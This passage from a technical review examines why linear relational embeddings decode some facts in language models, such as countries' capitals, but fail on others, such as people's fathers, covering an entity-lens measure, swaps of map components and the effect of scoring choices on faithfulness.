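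If so, the mistake is already in the subject state before the LRE is applied. An LRE for occupations might correctly turn this state into "rabbi", in which case the linear map would not be the cause of the error. A better map wouldn't help if the state doesn't contain the information about the actor.

However, this explains wrong answers better than low faithfulness. If the full model also relies on the mistaken state, it will answer "rabbi" too, and the LRE will count as faithful. Faithfulness falls if the model gets the right answer another way, which could happen if later layers attend to the token "Barry", which the LRE does not take as input. The state might also be a mixture of the two men, in which case small errors in the map could change the answer.

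Rohweder and colleagues give examples of these confusions but don't count them, so it isn't clear how common they are. They blame reference competition for the odd results within the university, occupation and instrument relations. For universities and occupations, the better their readout ranks the model's answer for a person, the worse the LRE tends to rank it, with correlations of about −0.4. But universities have another problem, since many of their names start with the same word.

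A simple test would be to add a description to the name, as in "the actor Barry Sobel", while still reading the state at "Sobel". If faithfulness rises for ambiguous names but not for unambiguous ones, mistaken identity is probably part of the problem. The test would have to leave out the occupation relation, because the description contains the answer.

### Would more mentions make a relation linear?

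Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes relations to become linear. Common facts differ from rare ones in many other ways, such as often having countries or languages as their objects and appearing in many different wordings. Rohweder and colleagues' LREs also do worse on capitals of rarer countries, but even within one relation, rare and common subjects differ in more than frequency.

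Testing for causation requires control over the training text. The closest experiment is in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives six facts, such as a birth city, a university and an employer. In the basic version, each person has one biography, with the facts in a fixed order. In other versions, each person has several biographies in different words, the sentences are in random order, or the full name replaces "he" and "she".

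They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Models that had seen only one biography per person memorised the text but got almost none of the questions right, while models that had seen more varied text did far better.

The variety also changed where the models stored the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes, which are small classifiers, to read the facts from the hidden states. After varied training, the probes could read almost everything from the hidden states at the person's name. Without varied training, the information was spread over the other words of the biography, so the states at the name didn't contain the whole answer.

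This is good evidence that training text can make facts linearly readable. But it shows the effect of varied wording and doesn't isolate the number of mentions. The two usually occur together on the web, because a fact that appears 2,000 times will usually appear in many forms. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the way texts present a fact has little effect on LREs, but the biographies suggest that the effect could be large.

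Wording seems to matter in real text too. For facts that appear more than 1,000 times in the training passages, Gottesman and colleagues' model is right more often when the passages name both entities explicitly than when they use a pronoun or a description. The model also forgot some very common facts during training and learned some that it had seen ten times or fewer.

Another result from the biographies may explain why averages over a relation predict LREs so well. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the text for only some people, whom they call celebrities, accuracy also rose for everyone else. The model seems to learn from the celebrities where to store a kind of fact, and then stores it in the same place for people who appear less in its training text. If real models work like this, a linear map could decode a rare fact because many other facts in the same relation are common. The father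 relation would benefit less, because texts seldom mention even a celebrity's father.

The invented facts are easier than facts about fathers in one respect. Most attributes have between 100 and 1,000 possible values, so on average at least 100 people share each value. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether varied text would also work when nearly every subject has a different answer.

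Other controlled studies include some of what is needed to answer this question. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* includes small transformers trained on sentences about relational facts, where a linear probe on the subject's embedding ranked the right answer first out of the whole vocabulary 71% of the time. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) splits its artificial facts into frequent and rare ones, but studies whether a model can learn to answer questions about them, not how well an LRE works.

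A direct test could use invented people and their fathers. Researchers would randomly assign each fact to appear 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times in the training data, and separately vary how many wordings it appears in. They would then estimate an LRE and compare its faithfulness across the groups, using only facts that the model gets right. Because common facts may help rare ones, they would also need to train several models, varying how often the relation's facts appear on average. If faithfulness for fathers stayed close to zero even when every fact appeared 10,000 times in varied wording, rarity could not explain why linear maps fail on this relation.

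## Does a linear map read the relation, or only what the subject already brings to mind?

Linear maps decode a country's capital but not a person's father, although in both relations almost every subject has its own answer and no rule derives it from the subject. Rohweder and colleagues think an LRE works when the answer is already prominent in the subject state, before the prompt names any relation. The state for France probably makes "Paris" likely in almost any context, while the state for a musician may make an instrument, a band and a few songs likely, but not the musician's father.

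### The entity lens

Testing this requires measuring an answer's prominence without using the relation. Rohweder and colleagues started from the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced as a way to list the words that a hidden state disposes a model to say. The lens averages the Jacobians from one layer to the last over a thousand varied prompts, and over the current token and all later ones, which removes what is specific to any one prompt. Multiplying a hidden state by this average and applying the decoder head gives every token a score.

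The entity lens narrows this to facts about one type of entity. To read the state s for France, Rohweder and colleagues take other countries as references, put each into the prompt "{} is known for", and compute the Jacobian Jᵢ from that country's subject state sᵢ to the final state. The lens has two forms:

noncontrastive: mean of Jᵢs

contrastive: mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The noncontrastive form is the subject term of an LRE, computed with a neutral prompt instead of the relation's own. It has no constant term, so it needs no β. The contrastive form subtracts the reference countries to favour what sets a country apart. For Russia, this was meant to produce "vodka" and "Kremlin" rather than "Europe".

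Subtraction can also remove the answer. Suppose the state for a French singer favours "French" by 3 and "jazz" by 2. If the reference is a Spanish footballer, both survive. If it is a French footballer, whose state also favours "French" by 3, only "jazz" is left. This happens in practice, as the median rank of "French" for 61 French people shows:

| Eight reference people | Contrastive | Noncontrastive |
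|---|---|---|
| None French | 47 | 64 |
| Four French | 115 | 82 |
| All French | 665 | 55 |

For 23 people who were not French, the contrastive form performed best with all-French references. No set of references is neutral for every relation, so Rohweder and colleagues came to prefer the noncontrastive form, though their main result uses the contrastive one.

To score a relation, they record the model's own top answer for each subject, using the relation's usual prompt. They then find where this answer ranks among all tokens in the lens's output:

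score = −median of log₁₀(rank)

A median rank of 1 gives a score of 0, and a median rank of 1,000 gives −3. On OLMo-3-7B, the median rank is about 3 for a city's country and 7 for a country's capital. For fathers it is about 5,100, for mothers 15,000 and for chief executives 32,000.

### How well the lens predicts faithfulness

Across the 28 relations, this score has a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness on OLMo-3-7B. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.5 to 0.9, because there are so few relations. The best frequency count, the number of documents containing the object, has a correlation of 0.57, so the lens is probably the better predictor.

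The correlation holds under several controls. It is 0.76 after controlling for either k (the number of subjects per object) or how common the answer's first token is, and 0.78 after controlling for both. Leaving out all relations about any one type of subject, such as people, gives values between 0.70 and 0.80.

Some of the agreement between the two measurements may come from their shared method, which these controls don't address. Both multiply the same model's subject states by averaged Jacobians. Rohweder and colleagues also read every state for the lens at layer 17, the layer where the LRE most often works best.

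Rohweder and colleagues have one measure of prominence that uses no Jacobians. For 14 relations, they had the model continue "{} is best known for" and "Here are some facts about {}. First," for 90 tokens each, and checked whether a distinctive word of the true answer appeared. It did for 96% of cities (the answer being their country), 69% of athletes (their sport), 11% of people (their father), and 6% of superheroes (their archnemesis). They compare these shares with how often the lens puts the true answer in its top five, and find a correlation of 0.57. Comparing the shares with faithfulness is more direct, and the rank correlation based on their published figures is about 0.70.

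Capitals and largest cities fit this explanation less well. The model mentions the capital for only 29% of countries and the largest city for 21%, yet the LREs score 0.88 and 0.92. A rank of around 7 in the lens is evidently enough, even when the answer isn't among the first things the model writes about the subject.

The lens does less well on six other models. The table compares it with the logit lens, a simpler readout that applies the decoder head directly to the subject state. All figures are rank correlations with faithfulness.

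| Model | Contrastive lens | Noncontrastive lens | Decoder head only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

On Qwen3 8B and GPT-J, the simpler readout, the decoder head, predicts faithfulness better than either form of the entity lens. This is consistent with the idea that prominence matters, since the decoder head also measures what the subject state favours without using the relation. But the entity lens isn't always the best way to measure prominence.

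The Wikipedia measure of Geva and colleagues counts how many of a state's top tokens fit the subject. Its correlations with faithfulness range from 0 to −0.55. So a subject state that is generally rich in facts doesn't guarantee a faithful LRE, because the particular answer has to be prominent.

The lens is also sensitive to its prompt. With "{} is known for", the correlation on Qwen3 8B was only 0.34. Rohweder and colleagues noticed that subject states at the start of a text were unusually large, so they put a line break before the name and got 0.66. The other prompts they tried gave 0.24 to 0.43 when they began with the subject's name, and 0.67 to 0.73 when something came before it, as in "Information about {}:". The position of the name seems to matter more than the wording. The line break has a sensible justification, but they added it after seeing a low correlation, and they used it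 for four of the seven models.

If prominence explains which relations an LRE can decode, it should also help explain which facts the LRE gets right within a relation. The evidence for this is weaker, because the correlation between an answer's rank in the lens and its rank in the LRE has a median of only 0.24 across relations and ranges from −0.40 to 0.66. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to problems in the datasets, especially names shared by several people and answers with uninformative first tokens. Those problems are real, but nobody has yet shown that fixing them raises the correlation.

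### Success by elimination

A straight line fitted to the 28 relations predicts faithfulness from the lens score. Rohweder and colleagues single out the relations that lie furthest from it, leaving aside two about presidents' years:

| Relation | k | Faithfulness minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Name → gender | 9.5 | +0.29 |
| Person → university | 1.3 | +0.26 |
| Landmark → continent | 189 | +0.24 |
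| Company → chief executive | 1.0 | −0.26 |
| Person → mother | 1.0 | −0.30 |
| Person → father | 1.0 | −0.38 |

In general, relations with more subjects per object do better than their lens scores predict, with a correlation of 0.60. Rohweder and colleagues explain this by elimination. If a relation has only a few possible answers, the LRE's constant can favour all of them, and the subject term only has to choose between them. For example, a violinist's name might give these scores:

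| Token | From the subject | From the constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| female | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| male | 1 | 10 | 11 |

People aren't usually known chiefly for being female, so "female" ranks well below "violin" in the lens. In the LRE, "female" ranks first because the constant raises both genders above all other words and the subject term adds slightly more to the correct one. A constant for fathers could raise men's first names in the same way, but the subject term would then have to separate one name from hundreds of others, and a slight difference is unlikely to be enough.

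For some relations, the subject term may contribute nothing. OLMo-3-7B's answer begins with "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, so a map that always gave "University" would score 0.59, the same as the LRE. In the gender relation, if the model answers with only two genders, always giving the more common one would be right for at least 10 of the 19 names, or 53%, and the LRE scores 0.53. The LRE scores higher on both relations than the lens predicts, but these results hardly count as successes.

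The gender result also depends on which tokens count as the answer. The table uses the exact token the model gives. For the main correlation, Rohweder and colleagues accept any word of the right gender, which gives a median rank of about 11. With that score, the relation would fall far below the line instead of above it.

The continent relation may lie above the line partly because of the contrastive lens. About three-quarters of the landmarks are in Antarctica, so most of the reference landmarks probably are too, and subtracting them would lower the rank of "Antarctica".

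Valer and colleagues propose a way to detect relations where a constant is enough. They measure how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, using the normalised entropy H, which is 0 if one answer gets everything and 1 if all get the same. They then compute

collapse = 1 − H(average prediction) + average of H(prediction)

The collapse score is 0 if a model confidently answers "male" for half the names and "female" for the other half, because its average prediction is an even split while each single prediction has an entropy of 0. If it answers "male" every time, the score is 1, and a map can reproduce its answers without using the subject. Gemma-2-2B scores 0.91 when asked whether sentences are subjective, so a faithful map for that question would be little evidence that the map reads the relation.

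However, elimination is not the main reason linear maps work. Lu and colleagues compared their trained linear maps with a baseline that always gives the model's most common answer for the relation. Across the same 28 relations, the baseline matches the model's answer about 20% of the time on average, while the maps match it 53 to 56% of the time, depending on the model.

### Swapping the parts of a linear map

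Rohweder and colleagues also separated the anchor and the subject term in LREs to see what each does. If the anchor carries the relation and the subject term carries only what the model associates with the subject, the subject term from another relation should work almost as well.

Such a swap needs two relations that have the same subjects and working LREs. The dataset has only two such pairs: capital and largest city for countries, and sport and position for athletes. A country is useful only if its capital isn't its largest city, since otherwise one answer would be right for both relations. Rohweder and colleagues used 22 such countries, nine from the dataset and 13 they added, and 24 athletes. OLMo-3-7B gives the correct capital and largest city for all 22 countries.

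An invented example shows how the swap could work for Australia:

| Token | Subject term | Capital anchor | Total | Largest-city anchor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Sydney | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Paris | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The subject term favours both Australian cities, and the anchor decides between them. By itself, the capital anchor would give "Paris" for every country.

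The actual results are close to this picture. The table shows how many subjects get the right answer when the anchor stays the same and the subject term varies:

| Relation | Subjects | Own subject term | Other relation's | Neutral lens | None | Lens for another subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 | 6 |
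| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 | 3 |

The capital anchor still gives 12 correct capitals when combined with the subject term for largest cities. The anchor alone gives none, so the answers come from combining the two parts. These results don't depend much on which example subjects are used to estimate the anchor. Across 500 anchors estimated from other countries and athletes, using the other relation's subject term gave correct answers for only one or two fewer subjects, on average, than using the LRE's own.

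The neutral lens is a weaker substitute. It nearly matches the LRE for sports and positions, but for countries it gets only 7 capitals and 4 largest cities right, while the LRE gets 12 of each. Computing the subject term with a prompt about the country's currency gives results similar to the neutral lens, with 6 capitals and 5 largest cities correct. So the phrase "is known for" has no special advantage here, and something about cities in the relation's own prompt helps the subject term.

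The athletes are an easier test than the countries. A position usually implies a sport (only American football has quarterbacks, for example), so a subject term that carries the position will tend to carry the sport too. The anchor alone also gives the right answer for six or seven athletes.

One constant can separate Canberra from Sydney only if the decoder head's output vectors for capitals share something that the vectors for other cities lack. This is plausible, because people write about capitals in similar ways. But no similar shared feature makes "John" more of a father's name than "David". A constant for fathers can favour men's names, but everything else has to come from the subject.

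The LREs did worse on the added countries, which are rarer in text. They got 7 of the 9 original capitals right but only 5 of the 13 new ones, and the counts were the same for largest cities. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve. The LRE wrongly repeated the country's name for Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam, and it gave "Paris" for Ivory Coast and Morocco and "Geneva" for Switzerland. The model probably associates these places strongly with the countries, as one would expect if the subject term carries associations rather than the relation.

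This test has two weaknesses. Rohweder and colleagues chose β = 3 after seeing an earlier version of the test that used the same athletes and seven of the same countries. More importantly, they could only run it on LREs that work. The father and mother relations would be ideal, because they share 748 subjects and both have people's names as answers, but their LREs almost never produce the right name, so a swap would have almost no correct answers to preserve.

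### One map for several relations

Christ and colleagues approached the same question by applying each relation's linear map to the subjects of every other relation and counting how often it gave the right answer for those subjects. If each map captured its own relation, it should fail on the others.

For the original 47 relations this is mostly what happened, though a few maps scored above 0.7 on a relation they were not made for. Few of these relations overlap in meaning, so Christ and colleagues built a set of 79 that deliberately do. In this set, the maps fall into blocks that can replace one another:

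- **Gender.** The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic all score about 0.65 on one another's subjects. The occupation map does better on characteristics than the characteristics map does.
- **Country.** The map from landmarks to countries also works on languages, giving the country where people speak them.
- **Antonyms.** The maps for adjectives and nouns can replace each other.
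- **Copying.** Some maps only have to repeat part of the subject, as with theorems named after mathematicians. The map for these also works for computer chips and their makers.

The blocks don't always follow the meaning of the words. Christ and colleagues expected one group for gender but found two: one for roles, such as occupations, and one for the names of people, such as actors and athletes. The blocks also appear in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

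Christ and colleagues conclude that a linear map extracts a broad property, such as a country or a gender, rather than a specific relation. The country block is the best evidence, because with dozens of possible countries a map can't do well by giving the same answer each time. The gender block is weaker evidence. With only two answers, any map whose constant favours "man" and "woman" will be right about half the time, so 0.65 is not far above what the constant could achieve. Christ and colleagues move the whole map at once, so their test, unlike the swaps on OLMo-3-7B, can't separate the effect of the matrix from that of the constant.

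Their second line of evidence is that the maps compress well. Storing a separate matrix for each of the 47 relations on GPT-J takes about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues instead trained a tensor network, which builds every matrix from shared parts. In its simpler version,

W = P(r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + … + rₘTₘ)Q

All relations share the large matrices P and Q and the small T matrices, and only the weights r₁ to rₘ differ between relations. The network computes these weights from the model's vector for the relation. With 30 small matrices, each 50 by 50, the whole network has about 600,000 parameters.

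Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the 47 Jacobian-based LREs, whose mean was 0.41. The comparison favors the networks, because they trained on most or all of the facts, while each LRE used eight. On held-out facts from the 79 relations, the networks averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving the most common answer. The networks seem to rely on information in the subject states, since small networks could not fit their training facts when Christ and colleagues replaced the subjects' and objects' vectors with random ones.

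Shared properties can't fully explain the compression. The original 47 relations have few properties in common, yet their maps also compress better together than one at a time. The maps must share some further regularity, which Christ and colleagues don't identify.

The networks' limits fit the idea of broad properties better, because a network could find the right property for a new relation but couldn't construct a new one. When Christ and colleagues left 20 relations out of training, the network could build a good map for a left-out relation only if a training relation had a nearly interchangeable map.

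### Answers that belong to one individual

Taken together, the two studies suggest two ways for a linear map to succeed. The subject state may already favour the answer, as with capitals, or the answer may be one of a few broad values that the constant can favour, as with continents. The scores on OLMo-3-7B can be sorted accordingly, with somewhat arbitrary cut-offs. The table gives the mean faithfulness and the number of relations:

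| | Median rank in the lens up to 1,000 | Median rank above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 subjects per object | 0.84 (6 relations) | 0.37 (9 relations) |
| More than 2 subjects per object | 0.83 (10 relations) | 0.54 (3 relations) |

When the answer is prominent, the score doesn't depend on whether different subjects have the same answer. This helps explain why capitals and fathers score so differently. Chief executives, fathers, mothers, archnemeses, Pokémon evolutions and currencies are all in the top right cell, and none scores above 0.40.

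Low prominence does not fully explain the worst scores. Based on the lens alone, we would expect a faithfulness of about 0.45 for fathers, but the actual score is 0.07. A father's name is not prominent, and it also identifies an individual rather than a broad property, so a map estimated from eight other people's fathers contains little information about it.

Wrong answers also vary with how well a linear map fits the relation. Lu and colleagues examined 13,960 cases where an answer from one of four models differed from the dataset's. About 81% of these answers were the right kind of thing, such as a different country from the correct one. This share was higher for relations that a linear map fits well, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. When naming a person's father, the models sometimes invented someone, such as a "Salomon Menuhin" for the violinist Yehudi Menuhin.

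This fits the idea that linear maps provide a general route to a plausible answer, but the scoring favours that result. An invented father counts as implausible because no such person is publicly known, even if the name is of the right kind, as "Salomon Menuhin" is. A model can hardly invent a country. The correlation also falls just short of statistical significance once Lu and colleagues control for the effective number of answers, so that number may account for much of it.

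A linear map can decode an answer that belongs to one individual. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 invented subjects, and each relation paired every subject with its own random answer. When the vectors were large enough, a linear map fitted on some of the subjects gave the right answer for nearly all the others, even though none of those answers had appeared in its examples. The transformers had learned to store every answer in the subject's vector in the same format, so one map could read them all.

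Real models may not do this for fathers. These small transformers were trained on all their facts equally often and on nothing else, whereas a real model benefits little from storing the names of obscure parents in a convenient format. The same researchers found that trained linear maps can read many facts about people from the subject states of five real models. But these facts were mostly broad properties (gender, religion, occupation, language, and place and century of birth) and didn't include parents.

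The evidence for the prominence explanation is still largely correlational. The swaps change the LRE but not the model, and no study has made an answer more prominent in a subject state and then checked whether the LRE improves. A low rank in the lens doesn't prove that the answer is missing. The lens uses a neutral prompt and a linear approximation, so the subject state could contain the father's name in a form that can be recovered only with the relation's own prompt or a nonlinear step.

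## How much of the failure comes from the way faithfulness is measured?

The way researchers measure faithfulness can explain some middling scores and several apparent successes, but not the worst failures. Many of the usual measurement choices raise scores, yet relations involving fathers, mothers and chief executives still score near the bottom. These choices matter much more for relations involving tools, headquarters and landmarks.

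### Scoring only the first token

Faithfulness compares only the first token of each answer. If GPT-J's answer is John Brown and the LRE's output fits John Smith better, the first token is "John" in both cases, so the example counts as a match.

This can happen more often in some relations than in others:

| Relation | Objects | Different first tokens (GPT-J) | Ratio | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
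| Person → mother | 962 | 380 | 40% | 0.14 |
| Person → father | 968 | 400 | 41% | 0.07 |
| Person → university | 69 | 37 | 54% | 0.64 |
| Company → chief executive | 287 | 208 | 72% | 0.06 |
| Superhero → archnemesis | 90 | 76 | 84% | 0.30 |
| Pokémon → evolution | 44 | 40 | 91% | 0.15 |
| Task → tool | 51 | 50 | 98% | 0.29 |
| Company → headquarters | 163 | 163 | 100% | 0.21 |

Even the 41% overstates how well a first token identifies a father, because some of the 400 tokens belong to several fathers.

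Shared first tokens can't explain why LREs fail on fathers. Two identical names always start with the same token, so scoring complete names could lower the score but not raise it. If anything, the 0.07 for fathers is too high, since a map that always gave a common name such as "John" would get a few right. Headquarters and tools have almost no shared first tokens, so their scores would hardly change. First-token scoring helps universities the most, since the word "University" alone is enough for the 0.59 on OLMo-3.

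Spelling can occasionally lower a score. Rohweder and colleagues found in their tests on countries that OLMo-3 writes "Sao Paulo" where the list has "São Paulo", and that "Delhi" counts as wrong because the list has "New Delhi". But a bare "N" counts as correct for Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau, and the errors in the two directions roughly cancelled out.

The first-token rule also determines which facts GPT-J is counted as knowing. GPT-J passes the filter for about 206 fathers, but it only has to produce the start of each name. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, report that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood. Some of the 206 answers may therefore be lucky guesses. This possibility doesn't explain the low score, because a faithful LRE would reproduce guesses too, but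 it weakens the claim that GPT-J has stored all of these facts.

### Years that begin with a space

On OLMo-3, the LREs for presidents' years of birth and election at first scored a perfect 1.000. Rohweder and colleagues traced this to the tokenizer, which splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3". The model and the LRE both predicted a space as the first token for every president, so they always agreed.

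They fixed this by putting the space into the prompt, so that the next token had to be part of the year. Faithfulness fell to 0.74 for births and 0.79 for elections. Even these scores may overstate how well the LRE predicts the year. If other years split into tokens the way 1743 does, the LRE only has to get the decade right.

Including the two false scores would also have weakened their main result, lowering the correlation between the entity lens and faithfulness from 0.74 to 0.42. LLaMA-13B has a similar problem because its tokenizer splits years into single digits, so every birth year in the list starts with "1". Hernandez and colleagues therefore left both relations out for that model.

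### Objects with several tokens

Chanin and colleagues tried to get around first tokens altogether. They estimate W and b from Jacobians as usual, but the target o is the average hidden state over all the object's tokens, taken from a layer before the last. They then run the map backwards to get a direction for each object:

v = mean of W†(o − b), scaled to length 1

W† is the low-rank inverse of W. The predicted object for a new subject is the one whose direction has the largest dot product with the subject's state. "Bill Gates" and "Bill Clinton" can have different directions even though they share a first token.

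| Method | Accuracy on Llama2-7B | Accuracy on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| All object tokens, earlier layer | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| First token, final layer | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Linear classifier trained on subject states | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The top two rows differ in both the tokens and the layer, so the table can't separate their effects. On GPT-J, about 98% of the test objects have only one token, so the improvement there must come mostly from the layer. On Llama2-7B, 28% have several tokens, and an earlier layer helped these objects the most.

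An accuracy of 0.81 isn't comparable with GPT-J's mean faithfulness of 0.59, because the method chooses from a list of objects instead of the whole vocabulary. It also needs at least one training example for every object, which rules out one-to-one relations such as capitals. For fathers, it could test only people who have a sibling in the dataset. There are at most 23 of them, because the dataset has 991 people and 968 fathers.

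No published study seems to have scored LREs on the complete names of fathers or chief executives. Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers but still use first tokens for their LREs. Children often share their father's surname, so a method could pick the right father from a list by matching surnames. A test on fathers would need to include other people with the same surname in the list.

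### Constant answers and small test sets

Hernandez and colleagues find that each LRE does better than random guessing, but random guessing is too easy to beat when one answer dominates. Always answering "Antarctica" is right for 74% of landmarks. Guessing evenly among the five continents is right for only 20%, and picking at random from the full list of answers, repeats included, is right for at least 56%.

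We can allow for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over a constant answer the LRE achieves. If c is the share that the best constant answer gets right, this is

(faithfulness − c) / (1 − c)

On OLMo-3, the faithfulness score for continents drops from 0.92 to about 0.69, assuming the model's answers follow the dataset. The score for universities drops from 0.59 to zero, and the score for fathers can only fall. The score for capitals barely changes, because each capital is the right answer for only one country.

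Chance also affects the scores more when few facts are left to test. If we treat the tested facts as a random sample, the 95% range for capitals on GPT-J is wide, about 0.65 to 0.97, because only 16 countries remain. For archnemeses, with about 22 superheroes, it is 0.15 to 0.51, so the relation might not be a clear failure. The ranges for fathers (0.04 to 0.11) and chief executives (0.03 to 0.13) are much narrower and far below the range for capitals.

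### The model's answer or the true answer

Some studies score an LRE against the true answer instead of the model's. The two scores can differ only on facts the model gets wrong. If the model is right about a share a of the facts, then

|agreement with model − agreement with truth| ≤ 1 − a

After the filtering by Hernandez and colleagues, a is 1, so the choice makes no difference to their scores.

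Without such a filter, an LRE can score much higher against the model's answers than against the true ones, because it can agree with the model fairly often when both are wrong. When Valer and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B for the language of a sentence, the LRE had an F1 score of 0.48 against the model's answers but 0.01 against the true ones. They found a strong bias towards "Arabic" and "Swahili", possibly because of the prompt that the LRE requires.

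An LRE can also give the true answer and be counted as unfaithful because the model gave a false one. Hernandez and colleagues told GPT-J twice in a prompt that the capital of England is Oslo, then had it complete the same sentence a third time. Over 11,891 such prompts about various facts, GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time, while LREs applied to the last mention of the subject gave it 54% of the time. Almost all of the LREs' true answers were therefore unfaithful.

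Christ and colleagues got a lower average on GPT-J than the original (0.41 against 0.59). Their description of the method has no β, and this could account for nearly the whole gap, since the original LREs average 0.43 with β at 1. They also score against the truth, but that choice of target may explain little of the difference.

They also don't mention removing facts that GPT-J gets wrong. If they kept those facts, even a perfect copy of the model would score badly on some relations, because GPT-J gets about 30% of the chief executives right, 21% of the fathers and 18% of the mothers. A low score against the truth would then reflect GPT-J's knowledge more than the relation's linearity.

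### The choice of layer and β

Hernandez and colleagues use the layer with the best causality score, which tends to be earlier than the best layer for faithfulness. The causality test replaces the subject state at a single layer, but later tokens can still attend to what the model computed about the original subject in the layers before it. The later the edit, the more of this information those tokens have already received. Faithfulness only requires reading the answer from the subject state, so it avoids this problem and can benefit from the facts that additional layers add.

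Chanin and colleagues found the same trade-off on Llama2-7B, even though they edit the subject at every layer. Causality is highest for directions estimated at early layers, while accuracy keeps rising up to layer 19. Choosing the layer by causality may therefore lower faithfulness considerably for some relations.

This could explain much of the apparent progress from GPT-J to OLMo-3. The five relations with the largest gains all have LREs that read GPT-J at an early layer:

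| Relation | Layer read in GPT-J (of 28) | GPT-J | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| City → country | 2 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Landmark → country | 6 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Product → company | 4 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Landmark → continent | 4 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Company → headquarters | 6 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

For OLMo-3, Rohweder and colleagues choose the layer by faithfulness, and the most common choice is about halfway through the model. A city's country may be linearly readable at that depth in GPT-J too. But early layers don't always lower the score. The LRE for a country's language reads GPT-J at layer 1 and scores 0.88. Scoring each relation at its most faithful layer in GPT-J would show how much OLMo-3 differs from GPT-J.

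The choice of β probably matters less on average, since mean faithfulness is 0.59 at β = 2 and still 0.52 at β = 5. Hernandez and colleagues chose 2.25 because it made faithfulness and causality agree best across relations, which partly explains the high correlation between the two scores (0.84). At β = 1 the correlation is 0.58. Individual relations may be more sensitive to β, and a separate value for each can help only those that need an unusual one.

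Choosing the best of 36 settings on the same subjects used for scoring inflates the OLMo-3 scores, most of all for relations with few subjects. If an LRE were right half the time at every setting and the 36 results were independent, the best score would average about 0.72 with 24 subjects and 0.53 with 950. The actual results are far from independent, so the true inflation is smaller.

The OLMo-3 scores also include the eight subjects whose answers appear in the prompt and the eight used to estimate the LRE. These 16 subjects have little effect on the score for fathers, which covers more than 900 people, but they make up two-thirds of the 24 countries in the score for capitals. The LRE gets 21 of the 24 capitals right, so if it got all 16 of these right, it got only five of the other eight.

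Results for currencies suggest that the effect can be large. Currencies score 0.40 on OLMo-3, but when Rohweder and colleagues considered them for the experiment that swaps parts of LREs, the LRE gave the correct currency for only 1 of 10 countries. That experiment used a fixed layer and β, and kept the tested countries out of the prompt. Under those conditions, the LRE did better on capitals, giving the correct one for 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset.

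### When faithfulness and causality disagree

The LRE for tools has a faithfulness of 0.29 and a causality score of 0.76. A faulty constant could produce this combination of low faithfulness and high causality. Suppose the correct scores for cutting paper are 8 for "scissors" and 4 for "hammer", but the LRE's constant wrongly adds 5 to "hammer" for every task. The LRE then chooses "hammer", which scores 9, over "scissors", which scores 8. An edit that changes the model's answer from "scissors" to "saw" would still work, because it doesn't use the constant. The edit doesn't use β either, so a wrong β could have a similar effect.

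So W may capture how the model chooses a tool even though the whole map rarely predicts the right one, and the low faithfulness doesn't show that the relation is nonlinear. To test this, one could keep W, re-estimate the constant from more tasks and try several values of β. If faithfulness rose to that of other commonsense relations, the problem was in the estimate. Near-ties between suitable tools may also lower the score.

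Constellations have the reverse pattern, with a faithfulness of 0.41 and a causality score of 0.27. The map often gives the right constellation from a star's state, but changing that state seldom changes GPT-J's answer. GPT-J may take the constellation from other tokens in the star's name, which the edit doesn't change, or it may use the state in a way that the inverse of W doesn't capture. Some of the 0.41 could also come from a constant that favours common constellations, which wouldn't help an edit.

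The two scores alone don't distinguish these explanations, but replacing the star's whole state with that of a star from another constellation would help. If the answer changes, the model does use the state, and the failure comes from the edit computed from W. If it doesn't, the model probably gets the constellation from elsewhere.

Causality scores from different studies aren't always comparable. Suppose an edit lowers "trumpet" from 60% to 10% and raises "guitar" to 15%, while "piano" is at 40%. Hernandez and colleagues would count this as a failure because "guitar" isn't the top answer. Chanin and colleagues would count it as a success because "guitar" is more likely than "trumpet". Merullo and colleagues use a soft score and a hard one, and only the hard one requires the new answer to be the top one. The hard score was also the most useful feature in their regression for predicting how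 often an object occurs in training text. Scrambling it lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, compared with 5 for scrambling faithfulness.

### The failures that remain

The table lists the eight lowest faithfulness scores on GPT-J, with the range that chance alone would allow.

| Relation | GPT-J faithfulness | Rough 95% range | GPT-J causality | OLMo-3 faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
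| Company → chief executive | 0.06 | 0.03–0.13 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
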